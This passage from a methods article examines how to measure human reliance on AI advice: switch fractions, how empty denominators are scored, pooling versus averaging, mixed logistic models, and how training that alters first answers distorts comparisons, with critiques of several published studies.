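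| Average across people | 20 trials each | 40 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| RSR, leaving out people with no such trial | 70% | 70% |
| RSR, scoring them zero | 57% | 68% |
| Right answers given up, scoring them zero | 24% | 29% |

A score of zero makes people look bad on RSR but good on the share of right answers given up, although both describe the same behaviour. The two rates should add up to 100%, but with 20 trials they add up to 81%.

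Leaving people out doesn't distort the averages in the table because everyone there has the same skill and habits. In a mixed group, it removes some kinds of people more than others. If the aid is wrong on two cases, a trainee who is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance of getting both wrong and dropping out of the RSR calculation, compared with 1% for a specialist who is right 90% of the time. The switch fraction tends to exclude the most skilled people instead. If people and the aid are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, 14% of those people will never disagree with the aid in 20 trials.

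He and colleagues probably gave an RSR of zero to people who had no right first answer for wrong advice to contradict. They report a correlation of −0.359 between changes in self-assessment and changes in RSR among 50 people who had overestimated their own performance. The reported p-value of 0.005 matches a one-sided test on all 50, so apparently no one was excluded. But these people were right on only about half of the questions even with advice, so some of them almost certainly had no right first answer that wrong advice contradicted. Zeros would also explain some oddly low averages. In the second batch, people who had earlier underestimated themselves had an average RSR of 0.30 and an average RAIR of 0.45. Taken literally, these averages mean that they abandoned 70% of their right answers when the advice was wrong but corrected only 45% of their wrong answers when it was right.

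### Pooling trials or averaging people

Suppose one person switches in 16 of 20 disagreements and another in 1 of 5. Pooling the trials gives 17 of 25, or 68%. Averaging the two people's rates, 80% and 20%, gives 50%.

A hospital that wants to predict what share of next month's disputed scans will end with the aid's label should use the pooled rate of 68%, provided that the two people continue to disagree with the aid as often as before. The average of their individual rates, 50%, is better for a researcher who wants to know how readily a typical radiologist defers, since it doesn't give the first person's rate four times the weight just because they disagreed more often. *Beyond AI advice* averages people's rates within each dataset for which it has their initial decisions.

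Pooling avoids denominators of zero, while averaging adds noise because it gives a rate based on five trials as much weight as one based on 20. Either method is acceptable, but a paper needs to report which one it used, because the difference between their results can be larger than the effect of a treatment.

### Why trials are not independent

Fifty people who each judge 40 cases produce about 520 disagreements. If these were independent, the pooled switch fraction would have a standard error of 2.1 points. But some people switch readily and others rarely do, so a tenth disagreement from the same person adds less information than a first from someone new.

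In the study by He and colleagues, switch fractions over both batches had a standard deviation of 27 points. With so few disagreements per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the true differences between people have a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. With differences of that size, the standard error in the example is 3.4 points instead of 2.1, and the 520 disagreements give about as much precision as 200 independent ones.

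Trials that share a case also resemble each other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode wrong advice on 46.5% of trials when the AI's verdicts from photographs and from technical details conflicted, and on 31.2% when they matched. With about 480 trials of each kind, a gap this large would have about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring if the trials were independent and there were no real difference. But the trials came from only eight car listings of each kind, and when the researchers compared listings instead of trials, the p-value was 0.086. A thousand more participants wouldn't have helped much, because they would have judged the same 16 listings.

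### A mixed model of switching

A *logistic mixed model* takes both kinds of overlap into account. It estimates the chance of a switch in each disagreement, using the treatment, whether the advice was right, the person and the case. For an experiment that compares an old display with a new one, the model could be:

*log-odds of switching* = baseline + *a* × (advice is right) + *b* × (new display) + *c* × (advice is right and display is new) + person + case

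Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.43. The model uses the logarithm of the odds because, unlike a probability, it isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. The person term describes how readily a participant switches compared with others, and the case term describes how often people switch on a case. The model assumes that each set of terms follows a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. It therefore pulls a score of 1 in 5 further towards the group average than a score based on more trials. People with no disagreements contribute nothing to the estimates, so they don't need an invented score.

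Suppose that people switch to right advice 40% of the time and to wrong advice 30% of the time with the old display, as in the worked example. With the new one, these rates rise to 60% and 35%. If people and cases didn't vary, the coefficients would be:

| Term | Coefficient | As odds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.85 | 0.43 | Odds of switching to wrong advice with the old display |
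| *a*, advice is right | 0.44 | × 1.56 | How much higher the odds are for right advice, with the old display |
| *b*, new display | 0.23 | × 1.26 | How much the new display raises the odds for wrong advice |
| *c*, interaction | 0.58 | × 1.79 | How much more it raises the odds for right advice than for wrong |

The interaction, *c*, shows whether the display helped people choose when to switch. If *c* were zero, the display would raise the odds of switching by the same factor for right and wrong advice. If the model used the bell curves of signal detection theory instead of log-odds, *a* would be *d′* with the old display and *c* would be the change in *d′*.

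### The choices in two recent studies

*The explanation makes sense* fits several models of this kind. Its 124 participants each classified three news items as left, centre or right. For each item, they then saw GPT-4's label with either a brief or a detailed explanation and classified the item again. One model predicts any change of decision, and another predicts movement towards the AI when the participant initially disagreed with it. Both adjust for initial confidence, political leaning, news reading and experience with AI. The researchers also refitted their main models with terms for participants and articles, since about six people judged each article.

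The detailed explanations roughly tripled the odds of changing a decision, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 1.1. The published agreement rates imply about 68 initial disagreements in the brief group and 76 in the detailed group. If nobody who initially agreed with the AI switched away, people switched to the AI's label in about 13% of disagreements in the brief group and 39% in the detailed group. The difference is large, but there was little more than one disagreement per person, which is too few to estimate reliably how much people differ in their willingness to switch. The study's power analysis called for only 54 participants, but it assumed an analysis of variance, not a model of switching.

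The models include a term for whether the AI's label matched the publisher's rating, but no interaction between this and explanation type, so they can't show whether the longer explanations made people more selective.

The independence problem recurs in the same paper's simpler test of initial confidence, which was higher in the brief group (p = 0.012). The test treats all 372 ratings as independent, although each person gave three. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.5, the p-value rises to about 0.08, which makes the imbalance much less remarkable.

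The preregistered model in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* covers 3,840 trials, with terms for the 240 participants and for the car listings. The study recorded no initial decisions, so the researchers modelled whether the final answer was right and, separately, whether participants followed the advice. In the accuracy model, the listings differed a lot in difficulty. If people were right 64% of the time on a typical listing, they would be right about 82% of the time on a listing one standard deviation easier and 41% on a listing one standard deviation harder. Differences between participants were practically zero. As a simpler check, the researchers also reduced the data to one accuracy score per participant and got similar results.

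When the outcome was following the advice, the interaction between showing separate verdicts and the advice being right was −0.019 (standard error 0.165). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.71 to 1.35, so the study could have missed a change in discrimination as large as either end of that range.

Neither study's main model allows people to differ in how strongly they respond to right and wrong advice. Some people are probably better at telling the two apart, and leaving this out of the model can make the interaction look more certain than it is. Adding a term for these differences requires more trials per person than either study had.

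### Treatments that change the first answer

In both studies, the treatment appeared with the advice. Training comes earlier, so it can change people's first answers and therefore which trials become disagreements. Suppose a course raises the unaided accuracy of the person in the worked example from 80% to 90%, but the person's errors are still independent of the aid's and the person responds to advice as before.

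| Measure | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the aid is right | 180 | 90 |
| Disagreements in which the person is right | 80 | 90 |
| Switch fraction | 36.9% | 35% |
| Agreement fraction | 83.6% | 88.3% |
| Traditional over-reliance | 44% | 37% |
| Traditional under-reliance | 12% | 6% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 49.2% | 55% |

Every rate in the last five rows changes, and a researcher could read most of the changes as better use of the aid. RAIR and RSR stay at 40% and 70%, but only because the example assumes that the person is equally willing to switch on every case. The course might instead correct 90 mistakes that the person was unsure about and would have switched on 60% of the time. They would still switch on 20% of the 90 mistakes that remain, so RAIR would fall from 40% to 20% and the switch fraction would fall to 25%. The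 person would appear to rely on the aid much less, although they would treat any given disagreement just as before.

The tutorial that He and colleagues tested in 2023 acted at this early point. Between the two batches of questions, participants answered four practice questions. After each one, they saw the right answer and, if they had made a mistake, an explanation of why their choice was wrong. The researchers wanted to correct people's views of their own ability, but they also expected the tutorial to make people better at the task. Any difference in the second batch could therefore come from changes in people's first answers as well as in their attitude to the AI. In the randomised comparison, no measure differed significantly at the study's threshold of 0.0125, though the switch fraction (p = 0.050) and RAIR (p = 0.031) were fairly close.

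The paper also compares people's accuracy before and after the tutorial. It fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave the first group an illusion of superiority or put them off the AI. But they had sorted people by comparing their estimates with their scores on the first six questions. People who score better than they expected have often been lucky, and those who score worse have often been unlucky, so some of this change would have occurred without a tutorial.

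In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether people use advice better when their confidence matches their accuracy. In the last of three experiments, 117 people predicted incomes with an AI that was right on 75% of cases. Before this task, 57 of them made practice predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right and too confident. This feedback also improved the answers they gave before seeing any advice, which were right on 78% of cases, significantly more often than the other group's.

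Agreement and switch fractions did not differ significantly between the groups, but the same switch fraction would mean something different in each group. With two options, people who are more accurate than the AI are right in most of their disagreements with it. The group with feedback was more accurate than the AI, so its members had good reason to keep most of their answers when they disagreed, and they switched in 27% of disagreements. The other group was no more accurate than the AI, so the AI was probably right in at least half of that group's disagreements with it.

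The feedback significantly reduced under-reliance on the traditional measure but, as in the table, better first answers alone can produce this result. Ma and colleagues recognise the problem and also report accuracy in cases of initial disagreement, which they consider less dependent on people's own skill. This accuracy did not differ significantly. The evidence that feedback affected final accuracy is convincing, but the experiment doesn't establish that people became more willing to take good advice.

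### Keeping the comparison fair

The safest outcomes for such treatments are those measured over all trials, such as final accuracy or the number of right answers lost per 1,000 cases, because a treatment can't change these denominators. Researchers can also split the trials by whether the advice was right, if they fixed the advice beforehand. In the course example, final accuracy rises from 84.8% to 90.9%. This rise is a fair estimate of what the course and the aid achieve together, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the aid differently. Reporting first-answer accuracy as well would show that it rose by 10 points, while the gain from advice shrank from 4.8 points to 0.9.

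As with the agreement fraction, every group should see the same cases with the same advice. *Adjust for Trust* prepared ten sequences of 30 problems, with the AI's recommendations fixed in advance, and randomly assigned participants to them. In *The explanation makes sense*, GPT-4 produced the two types of explanation in separate runs, and its labels for 8 of the 60 articles differed between runs, so the treatment sometimes changed the advice as well as the explanation.

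Even when everyone sees the same cases, trained people can disagree with the aid on different cases than untrained people do. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a separate group to find the cases on which untrained people usually disagree with the aid. They then analyse every trial on those cases, whatever the participant's first answer.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses a more limited restriction, comparing experts' acceptance of advice before and after the treatment only on questions they first got wrong. Before the treatment, experts received advice to change their answers only on such questions. The paper uses a logistic model whose standard errors allow for repeated answers from the same person. The restriction keeps the type of trial the same in both periods, but the questions experts got wrong in one period can still be different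 from, or harder than, those in the other.

Where possible, researchers should apply the treatment after participants give their first answer. *Adjust for Trust* showed explanations only after participants had committed to a first answer, so an explanation couldn't affect the first answer to the same problem. It could still affect first answers to later problems, especially since participants learned the right answer after each one. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing first-answer accuracy and initial agreement between the groups.

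Even training can come after the first answers if participants judge all the cases, take the course, then see the advice and decide again. After the course, they would correct some mistakes without the aid, so the study would also need trials with the advice hidden.

### What to publish

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports, for each condition, how often participants followed or overrode right and wrong advice. Readers can recalculate accuracy and agreement from these figures, but not the switch fraction, RAIR or RSR. For a yes/no task, a table of counts for every combination of initial decision, advice, final decision and correct answer needs only 16 entries per condition. For tasks with more options, a file with one row per trial is easier to use.

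| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of trials for every combination of initial decision, advice, final decision and correct answer, by condition | Calculate every pooled rate with any denominator, separately for each label |
| The same data for each trial, with anonymous codes for person and case | Average across people, calculate standard errors and fit a mixed model |
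| Number of people with an empty denominator, and how the study scored them | Check whether dropping them or scoring them zero changed the result |
| When the treatment took place, and first-answer accuracy in each condition | Judge whether the groups' disagreements are comparable |
| Decisions on the same cases without advice or with hidden advice, if collected | Estimate how many matches and switches would have happened anyway |
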